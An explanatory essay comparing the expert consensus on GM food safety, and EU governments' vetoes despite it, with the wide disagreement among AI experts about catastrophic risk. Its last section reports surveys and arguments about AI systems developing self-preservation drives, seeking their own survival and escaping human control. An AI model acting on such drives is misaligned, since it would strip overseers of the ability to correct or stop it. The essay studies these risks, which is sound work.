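# Expert consensus, expert disagreement and the politics of approving new technology

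## What counts as expert consensus, expert disagreement and a politicised veto?

Many governments require companies to get official approval before they sell a new medicine, pesticide or genetically modified (GM) crop, meaning one whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory. Scientists estimate the risk, and ministers or their officials usually make the final decision. For more than twenty years, national governments in the European Union have blocked or delayed GM crops that the EU's own scientific advisers judged safe. Experts on artificial intelligence (AI), by contrast, disagree openly about whether advanced systems could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. If scientific agreement did not prevent vetoes of GM crops, would disagreement among AI experts lead to more vetoes of AI systems, or to better-justified ones? The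 answer depends partly on what "expert consensus", "expert disagreement" and "politicised veto" mean.

### From the approval gate to the veto

An approval gate is a rule that nobody may sell or use a product until a public body has permitted it. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1829/2003* (2003), a GM food needs authorisation before it can go on the market. Applicants must first demonstrate that the food does not harm people, animals or the environment, mislead consumers, or leave them worse nourished than the food it replaces. Most products need no such approval. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of EU policy, consumers and their associations usually have to demonstrate that something on the market is dangerous, except with medicines, pesticides and food additives.

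The default is what happens to a product if nobody reaches a decision. A GM food stays off the EU market by default, whereas a trial of a new drug in the United States can go ahead. Under *IND Application Procedures*, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a company's application can take effect 30 days after the agency receives it unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". Opponents can therefore keep a GM food off the market by preventing a decision, but to stop a drug trial they need the FDA to impose a hold.

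Risk assessment is the scientific estimate of what harm a product could do and how likely that harm is. The European Union's general food law, *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), divides it into four steps. For a pesticide residue on apples, toxicologists would establish what kind of harm the chemical can do (hazard identification), at what dose (hazard characterisation), how much of it people eat (exposure assessment) and, from these, how likely and severe the harm to consumers is (risk characterisation). The law also created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which carries out the EU's risk assessments of GM crops.

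Risk management means deciding whether that risk is acceptable and what to do about it, such as banning the pesticide, capping the residue or taking no action. Because a risk assessment cannot always supply everything needed for that decision, the 2002 food law also lets officials weigh societal, economic, traditional, ethical and environmental factors, and the feasibility of controls. Similarly, for GM food, the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts each decision in the light of EFSA's opinion and "other legitimate factors", and the GM regulation requires it to explain any departure from that opinion. A refusal for reasons other than safety therefore does not in itself mean that the system has failed.

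The precautionary principle allows officials to take protective measures before science is certain of a suspected harm. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) lists the use of antimicrobials to make livestock grow faster among the principle's applications. Versions of the principle differ in strength. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, which the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) quotes, states may not cite a lack of full certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. The food law lets officials adopt provisional measures if an assessment has identified a possible harm to health and uncertainty persists, but they must keep the measures proportionate and review them within a reasonable time.

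The Commission placed the precautionary principle within risk management and called the choice of an acceptable risk "eminently political", but denied in the accompanying press release that this amounted to "a politicisation of science". It also wrote that officials should take due account of a view held by only a minority of scientists, provided that the minority is credible and reputable. On that reading, expert disagreement can help to justify a precautionary measure.

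An override is a decision to block or permit something against the advice of the experts whom officials consulted. In the early 2000s several EU governments kept national bans on GM products that the EU had authorised. FoodNavigator's *GMOs, the state of play* (2003) reported that EU scientific committees examined the evidence these governments submitted and in every case found nothing new that would justify reversing the authorisation. An agency also overrides its experts when it licenses a drug that its advisory panel voted against.

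A politicised veto occurs when elected or politically appointed officials, or governments by vote, refuse approval or delay it indefinitely on grounds other than the official risk assessment. The national GM bans fit this definition. "Politicised" describes who decided and on what grounds, not whether they were right. A minister who refuses a crop because voters dislike seed patents has cast a politicised veto, but one who refuses it because EFSA found it toxic has not.

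Vetoes and overrides overlap, but when experts are divided, a refusal can be one without being the other. If the official advisers split and give no clear advice, a refusal is not an override because there is no advice to contradict. If they report serious uncertainty and ministers refuse for that reason, the refusal rests on the risk assessment and is not a politicised veto either. Disagreement could therefore reduce the number of overrides and vetoes counted without making officials more willing to approve. A fair comparison between products has to include all refusals and long delays, and then examine the reasons for them.

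### Consensus about what, and among whom?

Expert consensus is agreement on a stated claim by a large majority of those with relevant expertise. It need not be unanimous. In *‘Consensus science’ is under attack*, the social scientists Altman and Cohen attribute its value to trained experts deliberating systematically over shared evidence, which each expert weighs independently. They add that experts can agree on a general pattern and still dispute particular cases. Doctors may agree on how well a treatment works on average but make different predictions for one patient.

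Experts who agree have often not reached their views independently. The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman argues in *Expert Disagreement* (2017) that most experts have not read the key studies on a given question and rely on colleagues who have. If each expert holds a view because the others do, the number who hold it is poor evidence that it is true. That number also depends on which experts are counted. In Sandman's consulting work on industrial plants, products and waste, chemists and toxicologists tended to rate the danger lower than epidemiologists and environmental scientists did.

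The claim that experts agree on needs to be stated, because a consensus can support either permitting a product or restricting it. Specialists agree that childhood vaccines are safe, meaning that for anyone at risk of exposure, vaccination is far safer than going without it. They also agree that cigarettes cause cancer. Specialists can fail to agree that a product is dangerous without agreeing that it is safe. Expert disagreement is a lasting division over a stated claim among people with relevant expertise. It may give officials more reason to refuse a product than agreement that the product is safe, but it gives them less reason than agreement that it is dangerous. GM crops illustrate only the first of these comparisons.

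Perceived consensus is how much the public or officials believe experts agree. It can be too low when an industry campaigns to create doubt. The tobacco industry did this with the link between smoking and cancer, and such a campaign can succeed with the public while specialists remain convinced. Perceived consensus can also be too high. Sandman wrote in 2017 that most US tobacco specialists considered electronic cigarettes roughly as dangerous as ordinary ones, while most British specialists considered them much safer. He judged that most US doctors and health officials did not realise the question was open and mistook the prevailing American view for the consensus of the field. When a profession is under attack, junior members with doubts have reason to keep quiet, which may add to the error. Voters and ministers act on what they believe about the experts, so a disagreement that nobody outside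 the field notices may have little political effect.

### Three things that "experts disagree" can mean

Two scientists who give a minister opposite advice about a new pesticide may be reading the evidence differently. One puts the chance that it causes cancer in farm workers at 1%, based on animal tests, while the other trusts those tests less and puts it at 20%. The dispute over the dangers of e-cigarettes was at least partly of this kind. Better data can in principle narrow such disputes.

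The two scientists may instead agree on the evidence but demand different amounts of proof. Suppose both put the chance of harm at 3%. One considers that low enough to call the pesticide safe, while the other would require a figure below 1%. Philosophers use the term inductive risk for the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Biddle, in *“Antiscience Zealotry”?* (2018), a philosophical paper on the GM debate, uses a pesticide example to show why deciding how much proof to require involves ethics. Wrongly concluding that the pesticide causes cancer mainly harms the companies that sell it, while wrongly concluding that it does not mainly harms the people exposed to it, such as farm labourers.

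If wrongly permitting the pesticide would do 19 times as much damage as wrongly blocking it, the expected losses are equal at a 5% chance of harm, because 0.05 × 19 equals 0.95 × 1. If it would do 99 times as much damage, they are equal at 1%. Two scientists could therefore agree about the tests and put the chance of harm at 3%, yet the one with the lower estimate of the damage would permit the pesticide and the one with the higher estimate would block it.

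A contributor to the US National Research Council's *The Age of Expert Testimony* (2002) observed that various sciences have adopted standards of proof to suit their own purposes, and that nobody knows the "correct" level of statistical significance, the cut-off researchers use to judge whether chance alone could explain a result. Scientists also disagree about the standard of proof for GM food. The standard safety test feeds it to rodents for 90 days, but some scientists want trials of two years, roughly a rat's lifespan. Biddle adds that many experts think a clean 90-day result provides no information at all about long-term harm. They object to the kind of evidence as well as the amount, so repeating the short test would not reassure them.

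Finally, experts may agree on the evidence and the standard of proof but value the outcomes differently. Some scientists and regulators care chiefly about whether a GM crop is safe to eat, while others give more weight to its effects on wildlife or on farmers' independence. Biddle cites golden rice, a GM variety with added nutritional content. SEARICE, an activist group in the Philippines, said it opposed the rice because companies were using the technology to take control of plant genetic resources away from farmers, not because of genetic engineering itself. A feeding trial cannot resolve that objection. Altman and Cohen hold that democratic government should balance competing values, and Sandman holds that technical experts deserve no special credibility on such questions. Ministers may have difficulty recognising these questions, since expert opinion, as Fileva warns in *What Do Experts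 Know?*, frequently contains values from outside the expert's own field.

In practice these disagreements are mixed. During the 2017 argument over US health insurance, Sandman noticed that the experts who worried most about poor people losing coverage also predicted smaller budget savings, while those who cared most about the savings predicted that fewer people would lose coverage. The estimates did not have to match the priorities in this way, which suggests that the priorities were shaping the estimates. A worse kind, which Biddle calls "dirty disagreement", results from ignorance, bias, irrationality or dishonesty. Biddle argues that it does not explain the GM debate as a whole.

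### Four combinations of experts and officials

Experts may agree or disagree about a product's safety, and officials may permit or block it. All four combinations occur.

| | Officials permit | Officials block |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts agree that it is safe** | Childhood vaccines | GM crops in much of the EU |
| **Experts disagree** | E-cigarettes in Britain | E-cigarettes in India, which banned their sale in 2019 |

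The two e-cigarette cases involve much the same international dispute but had opposite results. India's ban also shows that a block is not always a veto in the sense used here, because the country's own medical research council had recommended it. Where experts agree that a product is dangerous, a ban is consistent with the science, and the decision that needs explaining is one to allow the product, as with the legal sale of cigarettes.

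### Why "more likely" and "more legitimate" are separate questions

Whether expert disagreement makes vetoes more likely is a causal question. Answering it requires comparing how often officials veto products on which experts agree and products on which they are divided, with other things held as equal as possible. Voting records and experiments provide relevant evidence. The main difficulty is that products differ in several ways at once. A GM food faces a vote by governments and a default of no sale, whereas a new medicine may offer patients a benefit they can feel. Either difference could produce a gap in veto rates even if expert disagreement had no effect.

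Judging whether disagreement makes a veto more legitimate means asking whether the right body decided, by a proper procedure, on grounds that it was entitled to act on and willing to state. Court rulings help to establish whether a veto was lawful, and political philosophy addresses whether the people it binds have good reason to accept it. Surveys can show whether the public does accept it, which is a separate question. Legitimacy does not depend on whether the product later proves harmful or harmless. A minister who blocks a crop as a favour to a competitor, for example, gains no legitimacy if the crop turns out to be toxic.

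The two answers could easily differ. If experts disagree, the number of vetoes might stay the same while each has better grounds, because officials could point to a real uncertainty. Or disagreement might produce more vetoes by giving an excuse to politicians who wanted to refuse for electoral reasons, and those extra vetoes would be no better founded than a refusal against expert consensus.

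## How far do scientists agree about genetically modified crops?

How far experts agree about GM crops depends on the claim, though people who compare the crops with AI assume that experts agreed. The main official assessments agree that the GM foods now on sale are no riskier to eat than ordinary foods. A minority of scientists reject that finding, and some deny that any consensus exists. Scientists agree less about how the crops affect fields and farming.

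### The evidence on food safety

The most thorough review is the US National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016). A committee of 20 people from different disciplines heard 80 speakers, read more than 700 public comments and documents, and examined over 900 publications. Nearly all the evidence concerned two traits in maize, soybean and cotton, because few others had reached farms. One trait lets a crop survive a weedkiller, and the other makes it produce a protein, taken from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), that kills certain insects that feed on the plant.

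Companies that develop GM crops compare the nutrients and other chemicals in each one with those in a closely related conventional plant. The differences they found fell within the range already seen among conventional varieties. Researchers had also fed GM food to rodents. The committee criticised the design of many of these trials and warned that the accepted protocols use so few animals that they might miss real effects, but judged that the trials together gave sufficient evidence that the food had not harmed the animals. Livestock records from before and after farmers began using GM feed also showed no adverse effect.

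The committee had no long-term controlled studies in people. It compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with those in the United Kingdom and western Europe, where people ate much less of it. Cancer rates changed in broadly similar ways in both regions, and autism diagnoses in children rose about as much in the United Kingdom as in the United States. The committee acknowledged several sources of bias in these data. A comparison of whole populations could reveal a large effect but might easily miss a small one, or one confined to a few susceptible people.

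The National Academies committee concluded that nothing in this evidence pointed to a higher risk to health from the GM foods then on sale than from their conventional counterparts. It added that any new food, GM or not, may have subtle effects that even careful study fails to detect. The European Commission's 2010 review of EU-funded research came to a similar conclusion, as Collins notes in *Do Scientists Understand Genetically Modified Foods?*

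EFSA assesses GM crops one at a time, using a method described in *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies* (Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues, 2019). Assessors compare each crop with a near-identical conventional one and investigate any differences, including whether any new protein could be toxic or cause allergies. EU rules from 2013 also require applicants to run a 90-day feeding trial with the whole food, and EFSA can ask for a two-year trial if earlier results warrant it.

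Favaratto, Gleim and Smyth (2026), in *The global scientific consensus on genetically modified crop risk assessments*, offer a much larger number: 4,485 assessments in 72 countries by 2025, none of which found a GM crop riskier than its conventional equivalent. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they estimated the total by adding up the countries that had approved each GM variety, so it could not include assessments that ended in refusal. Many of the assessments also covered the same varieties, so they are not thousands of independent tests. Favaratto and colleagues want poorer countries to rely on approvals given elsewhere, and a large number helps their case.

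### What scientists think, and what the public thinks they think

Scientists in general share the official view. Funk and Rainie (2015), in *Public and Scientists' Views on Science and Society*, report two surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. The surveys found that 88% of scientists considered GM food generally safe to eat, compared with 37% of US adults. This gap of 51 percentage points was the largest on any of the 13 issues compared.

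The scientists were 3,748 US-based members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), from all disciplines. Most had probably never studied GM food, so the 88% measures opinion among scientists in general, not among toxicologists or plant biologists. Nor does it simply reflect confidence in modern farming, since only 68% of the same scientists considered food grown with pesticides safe to eat.

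Funk and Rainie found that 57% of the public considered GM food unsafe, and 67% thought that scientists did not clearly understand its effects on health. A later Pew poll asked Americans how many scientists agreed that GM food was safe. According to KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, just over half answered "about half or fewer" and 14% answered "almost all". Americans therefore perceived far less agreement among scientists than Pew had measured among AAAS members.

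Public doubt about GM food extends beyond the United States. Pew Research Center's *Many publics around world doubt safety of genetically modified foods* (2020) covers 20 places and, unlike the 2015 figures, includes many people who said they did not know enough to judge. Across the 20 places, a median of 48% called GM food unsafe, 13% called it safe and 37% said they did not know enough. The share who considered it unsafe was 62% in Italy and 70% in Russia. Australia was the only place where as many people considered it safe as unsafe, at 31% each. Scientific education made some difference. Among Dutch respondents educated beyond secondary school, half of those who had taken at least three science courses considered GM food safe, compared with 27% of those who had taken fewer. In *Public perception of genetically modified organisms (GMOs) in Montenegro* (2026), 76.9% of respondents thought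 that GM organisms endangered human health.

### The case against a consensus

*No scientific consensus on GMO safety* (Hilbeck, Binimelis and colleagues, 2015) is a statement that more than 300 people had signed by the end of 2013. The signatories hold that the evidence is too scarce and contradictory to conclude that GM foods in general are either safe or dangerous.

Their most serious complaint is about who did the research. They cite a review of animal feeding studies in which roughly as many research groups raised serious concerns about GM maize and soybeans as found them equivalent to conventional crops. Companies that sold the crops, or their associates, had carried out most of the favourable studies. Counting research groups gives a poor trial the same weight as a good one, so the even split does not show that the evidence is evenly balanced. But there is good reason for independent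 tests when a field depends on manufacturers for its data, and the National Academies committee called for public funding to follow up unclear early results.

Hilbeck and colleagues also object to the argument that Americans have eaten GM food for years without ill effects. North American shops did not label the food, so nobody could trace who had eaten how much. The National Academies committee, reporting a year later, partly answered this by comparing national disease trends, but it could not link any individual's diet to that person's health.

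A third complaint is that supporters overstate what scientific bodies have endorsed. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops*, for example, lists seven organisations, including the American Medical Association, as unanimous that food from approved GM crops is safe. Hilbeck and colleagues point out that the association acknowledged a "small potential for adverse events" and wanted the United States to replace voluntary notification before sale with a compulsory system. They also quote an expert panel of the Royal Society of Canada, which called it "scientifically unjustifiable" to presume GM foods safe without rigorous testing. These positions are compatible, because an organisation can accept the foods that have passed assessment and still demand strict testing of new ones.

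Their criticism of the European Commission's 2010 review is harder to answer. Its section on food safety cites only five published animal feeding studies. By their account, none tested a GM food that was on the market, and none lasted longer than 90 days. If so, the review adds little to the evidence on the long-term safety of any particular food.

Hilbeck and colleagues are less convincing when they infer scientific disagreement from international agreements. More than 160 governments have accepted rules under which countries assess GM organisms case by case, but governments can agree to test every product first and still agree on the results. The signatures are also limited evidence. The organisers accepted social scientists and legal specialists as well as natural scientists and physicians, and a petition shows only that there are dissenters, not how many qualified people declined to sign.

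Stirling, Glover and Millstone (2015), in *Regulating Genetic Engineering*, are more concerned with what safety tests leave out. They start with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which scientists identified in Britain in 1986. For a decade the British government and the cattle industry maintained that BSE was in effect equivalent to scrapie, a disease of sheep and goats widely assumed to be harmless to humans. Infectious material stayed in the food supply, and by June 2014 the human form of the disease had killed 177 people in Britain. Eradicating BSE early would have cost about £20 million, whereas failing to do so cost the government more than £20 billion. Stirling and colleagues add that if ministers had spent the £20 million, no evidence would have emerged that the money was well spent.

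Regulators call a GM plant "substantially equivalent" to its conventional relative when the two match in composition. Stirling, Glover and Millstone object that risk assessments assign probabilities to harms, although nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of some possible harms. Scientists' values and interests also influence which questions they ask, which data they treat as relevant and how they interpret them. A test that finds no harm therefore rules out only harms that researchers chose to look for and that were large enough for the test to detect.

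The comparison with BSE only partly holds. Officials dealing with BSE relied on a resemblance between two diseases, whereas regulators of GM food have feeding trials, chemical analyses and years of consumption as evidence. But the memory of BSE may help to explain why official reassurance about food is less persuasive in Britain. The three also accuse biotechnology companies of inconsistency for calling genetic engineering radically new when they want patents and routine when they discuss safety. This objection is weaker than they suggest, because a plant can be new enough to patent without being more dangerous to eat. The three do not regard GM crops as invariably unsafe, and they say they are open about their commitment to poor and hungry communities.

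### The Séralini affair

In September 2012 a team led by Gilles-Éric Séralini, a molecular biologist at the University of Caen in France, published a two-year feeding trial in rats that appeared to show severe harm. The team tested NK603, a maize that the US company Monsanto had modified to survive its weedkiller Roundup. Monsanto's own trial had lasted 90 days. Séralini's team believed that the data from that trial showed early changes in the rats' livers and kidneys, which Monsanto had dismissed as not biologically meaningful. The team wanted to see whether these changes would develop into disease.

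The trial used 200 rats, 100 of each sex, in groups of ten (Séralini, Clair and colleagues, 2014, *Republished study*). For each sex, three groups ate feed containing 11%, 22% or 33% NK603, and three more ate the same proportions of NK603 grown in fields sprayed with Roundup. Another three ate a conventional diet and drank water containing one of three doses of Roundup. A single control group ate the conventional diet and drank plain water. The team reported that treated females died at two to three times the rate of the controls and developed large mammary tumours sooner and more often. They also reported that treated males had 2.5 to 5.5 times as many liver abnormalities. Photographs of rats with large tumours attracted international attention.

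Groups of ten are too small to support much of this. Five of the ten control females had mammary tumours, compared with seven, seven and eight in the three groups of females that ate unsprayed NK603. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as eight against five about one time in three. All ten females in one of the Roundup groups had tumours, which chance would produce only about 3% of the time in a single comparison. But the team compared nine treated groups with the same ten controls, and the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely one of them is to look striking by chance.

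Other scientists quickly raised such objections. Nicole (2012), in *A Closer Look at GE Corn Findings*, quotes critics of the small control group and the lack of statistical tests on the death rates. Many also objected to the use of Sprague-Dawley rats, a strain that often develops tumours without treatment. The team had also annoyed journalists by making them promise not to consult outside experts before publication. EFSA reviewed the paper at the European Commission's request and found its design and statistics inadequate for a risk assessment. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment concluded that the data did not support the main findings.

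Séralini and colleagues replied that they had designed a general toxicity study, not a cancer study, which would have needed 50 rats per group. They had used the same strain of rat as Monsanto and taken blood measurements from the same number of animals per group. This is a reasonable defence of the blood tests but a poor defence of the tumour findings, which had made the study famous. Loening (2015), in *A challenge to scientific integrity*, defended the team and accused its critics of relying on entrenched assumptions and misrepresenting published work. One environmental health scientist whom Nicole interviewed repeated the familiar objection to 90-day trials, which does not depend on Séralini's results.

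The journal, *Food and Chemical Toxicology*, retracted the paper in November 2013 after what its publisher called "a thorough and time-consuming analysis" (quoted in *Advocacy Science*). The editor found no fraud but judged the results inconclusive. In *Conflicts of interests, confidentiality and censorship in health risk assessment*, Séralini, Mesnage and colleagues (2014) suspected industry influence. They noted that the journal had appointed a former Monsanto employee as an assistant editor after that person wrote to complain about the study. In June 2014 another journal, *Environmental Sciences Europe*, republished the paper with a note in which an editor said that republication implied no judgement of its content.

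By then the study had affected public policy. Partly in response to it, the European Commission funded a four-year project to test NK603 again. Steinberg and colleagues, who carried out the trials, used 50 rats of each sex per group to look for cancer and chose a strain less prone to tumours. They found no adverse effects from the maize. However, males died more often than the controls when sprayed NK603 made up a third of their diet, with 17 deaths from pituitary tumours compared with 12 among the controls. The researchers attributed this to the rats' greater weight gain, and noted that pituitary tumours were no more common in that group overall. The trials did not include Roundup in drinking water, so they count against Séralini's claim about the maize but do not test his claim about the weedkiller alone.

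Hilbeck and colleagues, whose statement shares an author with Séralini's paper, argued that by commissioning new long-term studies, the EU and the French government had implied that existing tests were inadequate. Séralini's paper, which official advisers had rejected, had helped to bring about research that dissenters could cite as a sign that the question was open. The new trials did not end the argument, and Mampuys (2020) records in *The Deadlock in European GM Crop Authorisations as a Wicked Problem* that the regulations stayed unchanged while the debate continued. The affair cannot explain how the vetoes began, because several European governments were already keeping out authorised GM products ten years earlier.

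### From eating the food to growing the crop

Scientists agree less about what GM crops do in the field, where the effects depend more on how farmers use them. The National Academies committee found that Bt crops tended to have a greater variety of insects than similar crops sprayed with synthetic insecticides. US rules required farmers to plant some non-Bt crops nearby as a refuge. Ordinary insects survived there and bred with the few that could tolerate Bt, which slowed the spread of resistance. Where farmers did not keep refuges, or the plants produced too little Bt protein, pests adapted. In India, resistance to two Bt proteins is now widespread in the pink bollworm, a cotton pest. In many places, weeds have also evolved resistance to glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup.

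Critics of GM crops cite the same resistant pests and weeds, so the dispute is partly about how to classify them. The committee found no conclusive evidence that GM crops had caused environmental problems, but a critic who counts resistant weeds as environmental damage would word that conclusion differently. Researchers also disagreed about some of the facts. Glyphosate kills milkweed, which monarch caterpillars eat, and researchers had not agreed that its increased use played no part in the decline of monarch butterflies. They also disagreed about how much GM traits raise yields compared with conventional breeding. Expert committees had reached opposite conclusions on whether glyphosate can cause cancer.

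Training and funding appear to influence these judgements. Hilbeck and colleagues cite a survey of 62 life scientists on the environmental risks of GM crops. Molecular biologists and scientists with industry funding were very likely to view the crops favourably, while ecologists and publicly funded scientists were more likely to be moderately negative and to stress what was still unknown. The sample is small, but the difference resembles the one Sandman noticed between toxicologists and epidemiologists. A government that consulted only molecular biologists might see a consensus on environmental safety that ecologists would not confirm.

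Safety tests help least with questions about who owns seeds and how farming is structured. The National Academies committee found that farmers who adopted GM soybean, cotton and maize generally gained financially, but that results varied widely and the cost of seed could deter poor smallholders. The supply of non-GM varieties had shrunk in the United States and Brazil. Researchers disagreed about whether patents help or hinder innovation, and the committee called for more research on whether concentration in the seed market was raising prices. Better data could narrow those disputes, but not the one over corporate control of seeds that SEARICE raised about golden rice. The committee wrote that policy on GM crops involves cultural and personal values as well as technical risk assessment.

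The 2026 review *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms* describes a consensus that the GM foods now on sale are as safe to eat as conventional ones, and that any new one still needs its own safety tests before sale. The consensus does not cover unassessed crops, the weedkillers that farmers use with GM crops, or the ownership of seed. A government therefore contradicts it by banning an approved GM food as unsafe to eat, but not by stopping farmers from planting the same crop because of resistant weeds or seed patents, although that decision may still be a politicised veto.

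## What do AI experts disagree about?

The central dispute among AI experts is whether future systems could kill a large share of humanity or escape human control for good. Their estimates of the probability run from almost zero to near certainty, though few deny that AI can do serious harm. This dispute is about systems that nobody has built yet, whereas the consensus on GM food covers products that scientists have tested and people have eaten for years.

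### How wide is the range?

Much of the debate starts from a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences, about 15% of those invited. Respondents were asked to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. On that assumption, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run outcome would be extremely bad, such as human extinction, while 38% gave at least 10% and one in ten gave at least 25%. About two-thirds of respondents thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, but nearly half of that group still gave the extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more.

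Answers also shifted with the wording. One group estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%. The second question covers only some of the cases covered by the first, so its probability cannot be higher. The 2022 survey produced the same anomaly. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers are not known to be good at forecasting.

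Some critics object to asking for probabilities at all. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report asking 4,260 AI researchers in 2024 to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and the team at University College London (UCL) concluded that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology". The two surveys are compatible, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fraud. The answers also varied widely, with only 11% naming the most common worry, malicious use. Another 4% named "alignment and control", which the team counted separately from existential risk.

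AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its own survey puts the UCL response rate at 4%, while the UCL team reports 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 99,516 invitations produced 4,260 usable answers, or 4.3%. Most of the researchers whom either team invited did not reply, and who answers can greatly affect the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an audience at Harvard University that answered nearly the same question as the AI Impacts respondents. The audience's median estimate (2026) was about 50% before the event.

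More recent panels specify the outcome and the date. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, regularly puts the same questions to AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, and to "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate prediction. For the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimated the risk of catastrophe in two scenarios. In the first, progress is slow and AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the second, progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best people at intellectual and physical work. The median expert's estimate for 2100 was five times higher in the rapid scenario.

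Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk in three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the specialists saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons. This procedure, called the Delphi method, can clear up misunderstandings, but the specialists still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, especially from risks without historical precedent. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried.

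| Source | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human power | None | 5% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress (medians) |
| Saeri and colleagues | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, with no new safeguards | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
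| Forecasting Research Institute | An AI-driven event causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |

These figures come from different questions, so the gaps between them do not measure disagreement. They suggest that experts commonly expect a serious AI accident or attack by mid-century. The public was less pessimistic, at 35%.

Uncertainty would remain even if the experts agreed. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that differences between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in the institute's early forecasts. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

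The nearest equivalent to the National Academies' review of GM crops is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who warns of extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who rejects such forecasts as a basis for policy. The report reaches no conclusion on whether people will lose control of AI. Expert views on how likely this is vary widely (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, 2026).

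Experts agree more about what to study. In the AI Impacts survey, 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes loss-of-control risk assessment. Experts who think a catastrophe is unlikely can support that research as readily as those who expect one.

### Controllable tools or uncontrollable agents?

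*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined the beliefs behind experts' estimates of P(doom), slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The 111 respondents were mostly academics who had published at a leading machine-learning conference. They rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and reported how well they knew various technical terms.

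The answers formed two loose clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that operators could switch them off and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The two groups differed less on what to do next. About 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought that people generally overstated them.

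Respondents who knew the literature on AI safety were more worried. Among those familiar with the term "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek certain things, such as their own survival, because these help with almost any goal.

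Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with these arguments than from rejecting them, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that people overstate the risks was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry may also lead people to read the literature, rather than the reverse. Respondents read a short article during the survey, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and it barely changed their views. But a few pages may be too little to test the idea.

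The sample has further weaknesses. About 10% of those invited replied, and fewer than a dozen respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the study. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so each group had knowledge gaps. When molecular biologists and ecologists disagree about GM crops, the disagreement similarly reflects their training as well as the evidence.

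### Three positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone, see disagreement among experts as a warning sign. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that specialists in a mature technical field do not disagree this much about how a machine works. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the research behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio warn about superintelligence, while LeCun dismisses the danger. By contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares think practically every scientist who worked on the first atomic bomb would have agreed that nuclear war could be catastrophic.

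A technology is usually safer while the science behind it is immature, because people cannot build a powerful device that they do not understand. Physicists who were still arguing about the structure of matter were far from being able to build a nuclear bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is an exception, because companies "grow" models by training them on data and can make them more capable without knowing how they work inside. They compare this to physicists setting off larger and larger explosions while still arguing about basic principles.

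They concede that disagreement does not prove them right, and ask readers to judge the arguments directly. Their point shows that a lack of consensus is no reason for comfort, but it also counts against confident predictions of disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky's own estimate as above 95%, which is hard to justify if nobody understands the technology well enough to predict what it will do.

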